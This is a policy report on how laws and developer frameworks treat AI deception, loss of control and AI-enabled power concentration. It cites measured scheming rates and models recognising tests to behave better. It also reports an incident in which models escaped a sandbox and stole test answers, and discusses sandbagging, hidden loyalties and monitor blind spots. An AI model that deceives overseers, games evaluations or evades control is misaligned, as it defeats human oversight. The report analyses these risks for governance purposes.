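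This avoids arbitrary thresholds, but it also means that dangers nobody can measure well get fewer formal safeguards, however severe they might be.

Developers nevertheless publish measurements of deception, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One method is to give a model staged tasks in which it has a reason to mislead people. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). They counted "covert actions", in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases. After the researchers trained it to reason about rules against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%.

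Another method is to look for deception in ordinary use. For its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had an automated monitor read the reasoning of GPT-5 and o3 in conversations typical of ChatGPT. The monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's answers as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's.

The deception rate for o3 is 13% on staged tasks and 4.8% in ordinary conversations. Both figures could be right, because the staged tasks were chosen to elicit deception and most ordinary conversations don't elicit it. A law that limited deception to 5% would therefore have to name the test. It would also have to state which models it covered, to prevent a dispute like xAI's over its coding model.

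Anthropic now relies partly on written argument. In February 2026, it conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its lower threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. These reports explain why the company thinks a model is unlikely to work against it. Outsiders can criticise the reasoning, which may be more informative than a score, but they have no pass mark to hold the company to.

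### When a model recognises the test

All of these measurements are less reliable if the model can tell that it is in a test. Schoen and colleagues found that the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

Imagine a model that never deceives anyone when it recognises a test, but does so in 4% of tasks when it doesn't. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its measured rate will be

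0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%

In real use, where the model doesn't treat tasks as tests, it would deceive people in 4% of tasks, ten times its measured rate. A model that deceives people in 0.4% of tasks everywhere would get the same score.

Models' awareness of testing has become a more prominent problem. In April 2026, Meta reported that Apollo Research had found its Muse Spark model more aware of being tested than any other model Apollo had examined. The model often reasoned that it should be honest because it was in an evaluation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't guarantee that it will show its models won't commit sabotage, partly because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

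An honest model could also notice that a scenario looks artificial, so awareness of a test isn't evidence of deception. But that awareness makes good results hard to interpret, and a company relies on good results when it decides to release a model. Bad results are still informative, since a model that deceives people even when it recognises the test is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

Monitoring real work partly avoids the problem, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. But the resulting count includes only the deception that the monitor detects. Training can also make deception harder to find. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to report the limits of their safeguards, and give the example that training on instances of bad behaviour may make later ones harder to identify.

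### Loss of control in the law

SB 53 mentions loss of control in two definitions, which set very different tests. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if this could foreseeably cause harm on the scale the Act specifies. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". To prove such an incident, an enforcer would have to show that a loss of control, which the Act doesn't define, caused death or injury.

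The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much this could leave out. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), the two OpenAI models involved escaped through a previously unknown flaw and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. If nobody was injured, the clause on loss of control doesn't apply. The deception clause might, but breaking through a barrier isn't obviously a deceptive technique. A third clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a prosecutor could argue that the risk materialised when the models escaped. OpenAI could reply that the damage was far below $1 billion.

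California's law therefore may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The company may have reported it anyway, but such reports are confidential. For deception, by contrast, the law doesn't require an injury, so the state could learn of a deceptive model before it hurt anyone.

The EU's Code gives much more weight to loss of control, making it one of four "specified systemic risks", along with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. A company that signs the safety chapter has to assess this risk even if the company thinks it is far-fetched.

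The company must also divide the risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Under the Code, a company can use different criteria for some other risks if tiers don't suit them, but not for the four specified risks. The company must then add a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The word "reliably" is open to argument, since the Code doesn't specify whether people have reliable control of a model that fails to follow a shutdown command once in 10,000 attempts. The AI Office could still act before a model escapes, and without proving that one would, by showing that a company's tiers weren't measurable, that its tests fell short of the state of the art, or that it went ahead without deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It would have some of the evidence, because companies have to submit at least five random samples of a model's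 inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request.

How well the AI Office can do this depends partly on its staff. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting said they wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to offer higher pay so that it could compete with AI companies for specialists.

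### Which companies have firm thresholds?

Developers have set their firmest thresholds in this area for AI that automates AI research. Such automation could lead to loss of control if models improved faster than people could check them.

Anthropic's threshold has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second requires the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so achieving that in one year would meet the threshold. An outsider with access to the company's data could check this fairly well.

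OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists "AI self-improvement" as one of three main areas to track, partly because it could create new challenges for human control. A model can reach the highest threshold by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 speed. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for accelerating research, but it removed the number from that threshold in 2025.

The thresholds for misalignment and autonomy are looser. Anthropic's covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic quantifies none of these criteria, and its only firm commitment is to report on the risk. Google DeepMind called its approach to misalignment "exploratory" in version 3.0 of its framework. The company watches for models that understand their situation well enough, and can act stealthily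 enough, to undermine human control. Meta's first framework had thresholds only for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its 2026 framework added loss of control.

OpenAI's most detailed treatment is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. It has three tiers for loss of control:

- In the first, a model can deceive people only in narrow situations and with a lot of prompting.
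- In the second, it roughly matches a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.
- In the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

These descriptions are clear enough to be useful, but the third tier is hard to test for because it is defined partly by monitoring that fails. If the monitors find nothing, the model might be well below the tier or well above it. To tell the difference, OpenAI has to test separately whether the model can evade detection, and has to assume that the test shows the model's full ability.

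OpenAI describes its tiers for cyberattacks as "measurable thresholds" that it uses to make decisions. It calls its loss-of-control tiers, except those for self-improvement, "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially. The Code requires measurable tiers for both risks, so the AI Office would have good grounds to ask OpenAI how it measures the exploratory ones.

### Why biological and cyber risks are easier

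Developers have better tests for weapons and hacking than for deception because they can usually see whether a model succeeded at the task. Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices with biology by giving two similar groups the same harmless laboratory task, one with the model and one without. They can measure hacking by building a practice network and seeing whether the model gets in. Unlike these tests, a test for deception depends on what the model is trying to achieve, because it has to separate a lie from a mistake.

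A bad result in these areas also has clearer consequences. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, it stopped some of its work on the model. Anthropic still firmly commits to safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

However, how to define and measure these risks is not fully settled. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Nolan reports that after the July break-in, the founder of The Midas Project thought that by a plain reading of the threshold, the models had crossed it, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the models had crossed it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as recently as May 2026, and OpenAI admits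 that nobody can fully study nuclear risks without classified information.

Sandbagging could also spoil these tests, since a model that deliberately underperforms on a hacking test looks safer than it is. Companies therefore need some assurance that a model isn't deceiving them before they can trust any of its other test results. This is probably the best argument for putting more resources into work on deception than the law on deception alone would prompt.

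Safeguards against a risk that is hard to measure can be tied to a test for one that is easier to measure. Under the rule behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a High rating for hacking, which OpenAI can measure, is supposed to trigger safeguards against misalignment, which is much harder to measure. OpenAI's defence was that the rule covers only models able to work independently for long periods. That defence would be harder to use for the models in the July break-in, which reportedly worked on their own for days.

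### Does a bad result oblige a company to act?

In California, a developer that catches its model deceiving it may have to report the deception, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to fix the model or stop using it. Any such duty has to come from the company's own framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI gives that status to its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework.

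The Frontier Governance Framework's safeguards section commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high. It doesn't repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model. If this arrangement was already in place in August, California might have struggled to enforce that promise when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. The state could argue that both documents are frameworks under the Act, as it could for Anthropic's two, but no court has decided the question.

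California would also struggle to find out about a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The audits that lawmakers dropped from the bill would have helped, though only from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The lack of verification matters more for deception than for most risks because evidence of deception is usually in a company's internal logs.

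The EU's Code creates the clearest obligation. If a company finds that the risk of loss of control is unacceptable, or soon will be, it has to act before going further, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then reassess the risk. The company decides what is acceptable, but it has to send the AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

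### Closer to privacy or to an aspiration?

Preventing deception is still closer to an aspiration than a legal requirement. The law mentions deception, but mostly as something to report or to guard against in tests. No developer has a legal duty to keep its models' dishonesty below a stated level, and there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest, but it was applying an internal standard that it could have lowered.

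The strongest opposing argument is that only modest changes are needed to regulate deception the way privacy is regulated. Developers already measure deception in ordinary conversations, and customers dislike it. A regulator could name a test and a maximum rate, then tighten both as the methods improve. I think this would work fairly well for deception that users encounter, such as false claims to have finished a task, but much less well for deception of developers that occurs only when a model's inputs suggest that nobody is checking, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

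In the United States, preventing loss of control is closer to an aspiration, because the law mainly requires companies to describe their approach and to report an incident after somebody has been hurt. In Europe, its legal status is somewhat closer to that of privacy, because developers have a legal duty to mitigate the risk, the Code specifies some of what that duty involves, and the Commission can fine them.

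This may be true only on paper, because the companies write their own tiers, OpenAI calls most of its own exploratory, and the Commission hasn't yet fined anyone. Companies are also more likely to comply only symbolically with a duty that nobody can measure. But privacy law began with vague duties too, such as the GDPR's requirement of "appropriate" security, and regulators gave them meaning by deciding cases. The AI Office could do the same for loss of control by first rejecting a tier that a company can't explain how to measure.

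## Does anything enforceable stop AI from concentrating power?

An obedient model can help somebody take unchecked power, so a rule against power concentration has to restrain the model's operator, who may run the company or the government. No American law on frontier AI does this directly. The closest substitute is a set of commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in 2025. Anthropic put its best-known limits on government power into a contract, and the government responded by blacklisting the company.

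### How AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the concern most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who might refuse, and that AI could make those people unnecessary.

Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of 20 people, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, even though each remaining person is as likely to refuse as before.

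Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes to a coup, which could be combined. The leaders of an AI company might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty to them. The model could then pass every test, spread to customers, including the armed forces, and serve that person when it mattered. It might pass the loyalty on to later models it helped to train. Or a head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeyed no one else. That leader might have won a fair election and then dismantled the checks on the office one by one.

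Under one set of proposals, developers would forbid their models to assist a coup, even when the developer's own staff ask. The proposals also include outside audits for hidden loyalties, security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with a model, and access to the most powerful systems for several parties at once. Governments would require military AI to obey the law and wouldn't let it answer to one person.

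The argument depends on AI that can replace people on a large scale, and the first route also needs a company with a big lead. The small gaps between American developers make exclusive access less likely for now, but the leader could pull further ahead if AI takes over AI research. Models that refuse illegitimate orders also have to recognize them, and they could mistakenly refuse a legitimate order or obey an illegitimate one. Soldiers can make the same mistakes, but copies of a model share the same weights, so they could all make the same mistake at once.

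### What the AI laws leave out

California's SB 53 doesn't mention power concentration. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, and models that evade control, so it doesn't cover a model that follows its owner's instructions to help rig an election. SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which leaves out many of the ways a head of government could use AI to concentrate power. New York's RAISE Act follows California's definition closely.

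The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further, listing concentration of power in an appendix among the risks a company should consider when it looks for systemic risks. But it isn't one of the four risks that every company signing the safety chapter has to assess, so a company could consider it briefly and move on. The AI Act itself exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

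Older law covers some of the gap. Competition authorities can block a merger between two developers or sue one that shuts out its rivals, and either step helps keep powerful AI under the control of several companies. But American competition law doesn't forbid a company to dominate a market by making a better product, and it doesn't stop a government from using AI to concentrate power.

The US Constitution restrains the government but not private companies, and its protections against surveillance have gaps that AI could widen. For example, agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI system could turn records on millions of people into a profile of each person, which would be too much work for a few analysts.

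### OpenAI's Charter and profit cap

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made one of the earliest promises on this subject when it pledged to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

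The profit cap gave the first promise some financial backing. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If OpenAI had come to dominate the economy, the nonprofit would have received most of the gains.

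In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate its business from the nonprofit. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they supervise charities. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". After a year of negotiation, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in partial control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The table draws on *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan.

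| | Before the restructuring | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large profits | Go to the nonprofit above a cap | No cap; the nonprofit holds 26% of the company and may get more |
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| AGI, once built | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right |
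| Charter | Guides the whole organisation | Guides the new company, but isn't in its certificate of incorporation |

The change to the profit cap probably matters most for economic power. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and the nonprofit also received a warrant for more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain couldn't say whether the new arrangement was worth as much as the old one, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed the full terms of either. The group also worries that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed.

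### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, sets out the company's commitments to the state. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's usual risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend all the board's meetings. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

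A court in San Francisco has jurisdiction over disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI therefore can't rewrite these promises whenever it likes, the way it can rewrite its safety framework. Of the commitments in this report that bear on power concentration, these have the strongest legal backing.

The memorandum doesn't fully define "safety and security." If OpenAI sold a model to a government that wanted to track its opponents, the directors might call the sale an ordinary commercial decision, which would let them weigh profit against the mission. An attorney general would then have to persuade a court that it was a safety issue. The notice requirement gives the state time to object but doesn't expressly give it a veto.

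The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit's and the company's boards consisted of almost the same people, so the nonprofit might not be much of a check on the company. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

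The promise to avoid unduly concentrating power is weaker still. OpenAI agreed with California to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain calls this an important concession, but acknowledges that the commitment to stop and assist a rival would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to be legally binding. The same seems true of the promise about power. Nobody has defined "unduly", so an attorney general who tried to enforce that promise would have little to measure OpenAI's conduct against.

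### Anthropic's constitution and trust

Anthropic has tried to build a similar restraint into its model, Claude. In January 2026, it published a new constitution, a training document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

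Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering how somebody is gaining it, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. One of Claude's few absolute rules is to refuse to help in the most extreme cases, such as an attempt to seize total control over a society. In lesser cases, Claude has to weigh the circumstances.

This closely follows the first safeguard Davidson and his co-authors proposed. It could also work faster than a court, because the refusal would come before the harm. But training doesn't guarantee the behaviour, and a thief or insider with the weights could try to train it away. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, which covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. No outsider can sue if Claude helps with something the constitution tells it to refuse.

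Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust restrains the company's leaders through its board. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board. The trustees could therefore replace directors who abused the company's position. But they don't run the company or approve individual sales, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without their consent. OpenAI's undertakings are harder to undo, because OpenAI can't end them without a public official's agreement.

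### How companies dropped their bans on military use

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. That June, Anthropic made exceptions to its rules for selected government agencies. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

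No law had required any of these bans or prevented the companies from dropping them. Selling to an army isn't the same as helping someone seize power, and one of Anthropic's reasons for working with the military is that a democracy with weak armed forces may be easier for others to dominate. But the bans had ruled out some of the most dangerous uses without anyone having to decide whether a particular use was legitimate.

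By 2025, Anthropic's remaining limits were in its contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That July, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude Gov for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

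### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The contract's wording mattered because permission for all lawful uses includes anything that AI has only just made possible and the law doesn't forbid.

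In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was indispensable to national security.

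Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater".

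Hegseth then designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
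| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo. The memo's author had written to Amodei on 4 March, after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

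Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it couldn't switch Claude off remotely. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon couldn't keep using an old one indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at intentional subversion and that any replacement supplier would now face the same threat.

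The majority's reasoning could affect how companies train models, not only their contracts. If training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation, a developer that trains its model to refuse to help with a coup might also count as a supply chain risk. The court wasn't asked that question, and later judges may read the decision more narrowly. Still, the decision gives companies that sell to the government a reason not to train models to refuse in this way, which is one of the main safeguards Davidson and his co-authors recommend.

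On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

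### Should a supplier have a say?

The best argument for the Pentagon is also about unchecked power, since voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The appeals court also worried about a model shutting down during an operation.

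There is little evidence that Anthropic wanted such control. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, saying under oath that the company had offered to state in the contract that it had no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Hegseth's side said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them for permission if it ever needed an exception to the limits. That would be a kind of veto, though only over the two prohibited uses.

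How much a supplier's refusal restrains a government depends mostly on whether the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. In that market, a company that refuses to sell is much like a person who refuses to work on a weapon. If one company were years ahead of its competitors, its refusal would come closer to a veto over national policy, and Thayer's objection would be much stronger.

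### A promise in a contract with the party it restrains

A contract normally lets each party enforce the other's promises. Here, Anthropic wanted to enforce a limit on its customer, the Pentagon, but was badly placed to do so. It couldn't block a prohibited use, and because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, it might never have learned of a breach. If it had found one, it would have had to sue one of its largest potential customers, probably over classified work.

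The Pentagon could also demand new terms, and it had powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions in lost business. Lin's ruling protects the company from some forms of retaliation, but it does not oblige the government to accept the limits. Even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, the Pentagon could still buy from a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses.

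Anthropic nevertheless kept its promise at great expense, although no law required it to. This is one of the clearest exceptions to the idea that companies keep only the commitments the law enforces. The promise prevented Claude from being sold for two uses Anthropic thought dangerous, but it couldn't stop the government from seeking the same help elsewhere. A statute forbidding those uses would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and wouldn't leave a company's executives to set the limits.

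### Is this the least anchored of the three goals?

Laws written for AI impose some reporting or assessment duties specifically for deception and loss of control, but none specifically for concentration of power.

A lawyer could fairly reply that the relevant protections are in general law rather than AI law. Overthrowing a government, rigging an election and sabotaging a military system are already crimes. Constitutions exist largely to prevent the concentration of power, and they have been tested for far longer than any AI regulator. General law has nothing comparable for loss of control, so legislators may have been sensible to focus on dangers that older law had missed.

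The reply works best against a company's leaders, as long as the state is still independent of them. Prosecutors could charge executives who plotted a coup, and in OpenAI's case an attorney general could act earlier if the nonprofit's directors neglected their duties. The reply works less well against hidden loyalties. Planting one in a military model would almost certainly be illegal, but no American law requires developers to search for them, so prosecutors might not find out until the model acted.

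General law is weakest against a government that uses AI to escape limits on its power. The officials who would have to enforce the law may work for the person breaking it, and in the past the law has worked partly because officials were willing to refuse orders. If AI does their work, fewer people will be able to uphold the law, even if the law itself doesn't change. Against a government, preventing power concentration therefore has the least enforceable support of the three goals, even counting general law. Anthropic's experience will probably also make other suppliers more reluctant to put their own limits in government contracts.

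## How can a vague safety goal be made specific enough to audit?

OpenAI's promise not to "unduly concentrate power" is too vague to check, as are most promises about deception and loss of control. Nobody can yet measure these dangers well, but a company can promise to look for them in a stated way, by a stated date, and to act on what it finds. An outsider can then check whether the company kept that promise.

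### What an auditable commitment has to state

Wang and colleagues had to turn the White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score any company. They recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. The disputes of the past three years suggest that the text of a commitment needs to settle nine things.

| What the text should state | What can happen if it doesn't |
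|---|---|
| Who acts | Google DeepMind now refers to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who decides |
| Which models it covers | xAI said that its limit on dishonesty didn't apply to a coding model |
| What triggers the duty | OpenAI and The Midas Project disagree about when a "High" hacking rating requires safeguards against misalignment |
| The test | OpenAI's o3 was deceptive in 13% of cases on one measure and 4.8% on another |
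| What evidence the company keeps | An auditor who arrives a year later finds no logs |
| The deadline | Google published a model card three weeks after people could use the model |
| The consequence of a bad result | The company records the result and carries on |
| Who verifies it | Only OpenAI could see how much computing power its Superalignment team received |
| How the company may change the text | Meta replaced its framework with a different file under the same version number |

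### How specific are today's frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the most detailed answer. Six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it is willing to accept in each area.

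A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two more checked every score for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft and Amazon at 18%, xAI and Nvidia at 16%, Magic at 11%, Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals. The room for improvement is greatest in governance, where the median was 20% and matching the best scores would have earned 75%. In risk analysis, matching them would have earned only 39%, which suggests that nobody has worked out how to do some of it.

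Companies did worst on several criteria that matter a good deal to an auditor.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve scored 0% |
| Set a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% | Nobody scored above 10% |
| Look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet | Nine scored 0% and three scored at most 10% |
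| Define how much risk is acceptable | Everyone scored below 25% |
| Provide assurance against loss of control | The median was 6% |
| Have an executive in charge of risk | The median was 0% |

These scores measure what the documents contain, not whether the promises are good or whether companies keep them. A company could score well for having a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are already out of date for some companies. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic and Naver scored highest for saying how often they would repeat their tests, and both have since dropped part of that promise.

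### A worked example: deception

Suppose a developer has promised, "We will prevent our models from deceiving us." Nobody could show that it had kept this promise, and a single lie would break it. The developer could replace it with something like this:

> Each quarter, an outside reviewer will draw 3,000 sessions at random from a complete list of the sessions in which any of our models, released or not, worked as an agent inside the company. The reviewer will read the model's reasoning, messages and actions. A session fails if the model told a person or a monitor something false about its work when its logs show it had the correct information, or if it hid an action it had to report. We will keep all logs for two years. The reviewer will publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter, and we may redact only security details. If any session fails, our head of safety will publish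 an explanation within 30 days. If the failure rate could plausibly exceed 0.5%, we will cut off the model's access to training code and model weights until a new sample shows otherwise. We will give 90 days' notice of any change to this commitment and list what it alters.

The definition of failure doesn't require reviewers to prove what the model intended. Applying it still takes judgement, but two reviewers with the same logs should usually agree.

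If the reviewer finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Call that rate *p*. The chance that one randomly chosen session is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 3,000 are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, the chance of a clean sample would have been less than 5%.

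This assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer catches only half, the chance that a session produces a finding is *p*/2, and the same calculation gives *p*/2 ≈ 0.1%, or *p* ≈ 0.2%. At that rate, a company that runs a million sessions a quarter could have 2,000 deceptive ones and still get a clean report.

One or two failures raise the bound without triggering the restriction. If the reviewer catches half of all failures, finding one puts the bound at about 0.3%, two at 0.4%, and three at just over 0.5%, which would trigger the restriction. A model that deceives people in one session out of 10,000 would produce at least one finding in about 14% of audits, but would almost never produce three. The company therefore has to explain an isolated failure but doesn't lose the use of a good model because of bad luck.

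### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the list of sessions is complete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons to doubt this. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found that it missed sessions that one agent had started from within another. Changing a single setting could also make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which would then probably go unmonitored. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from OpenAI's transcripts. If 10% of sessions were missing from the list and the model had deceived people in all of them, the true rate of deception could exceed 10% even if the listed sessions were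 sampled perfectly.

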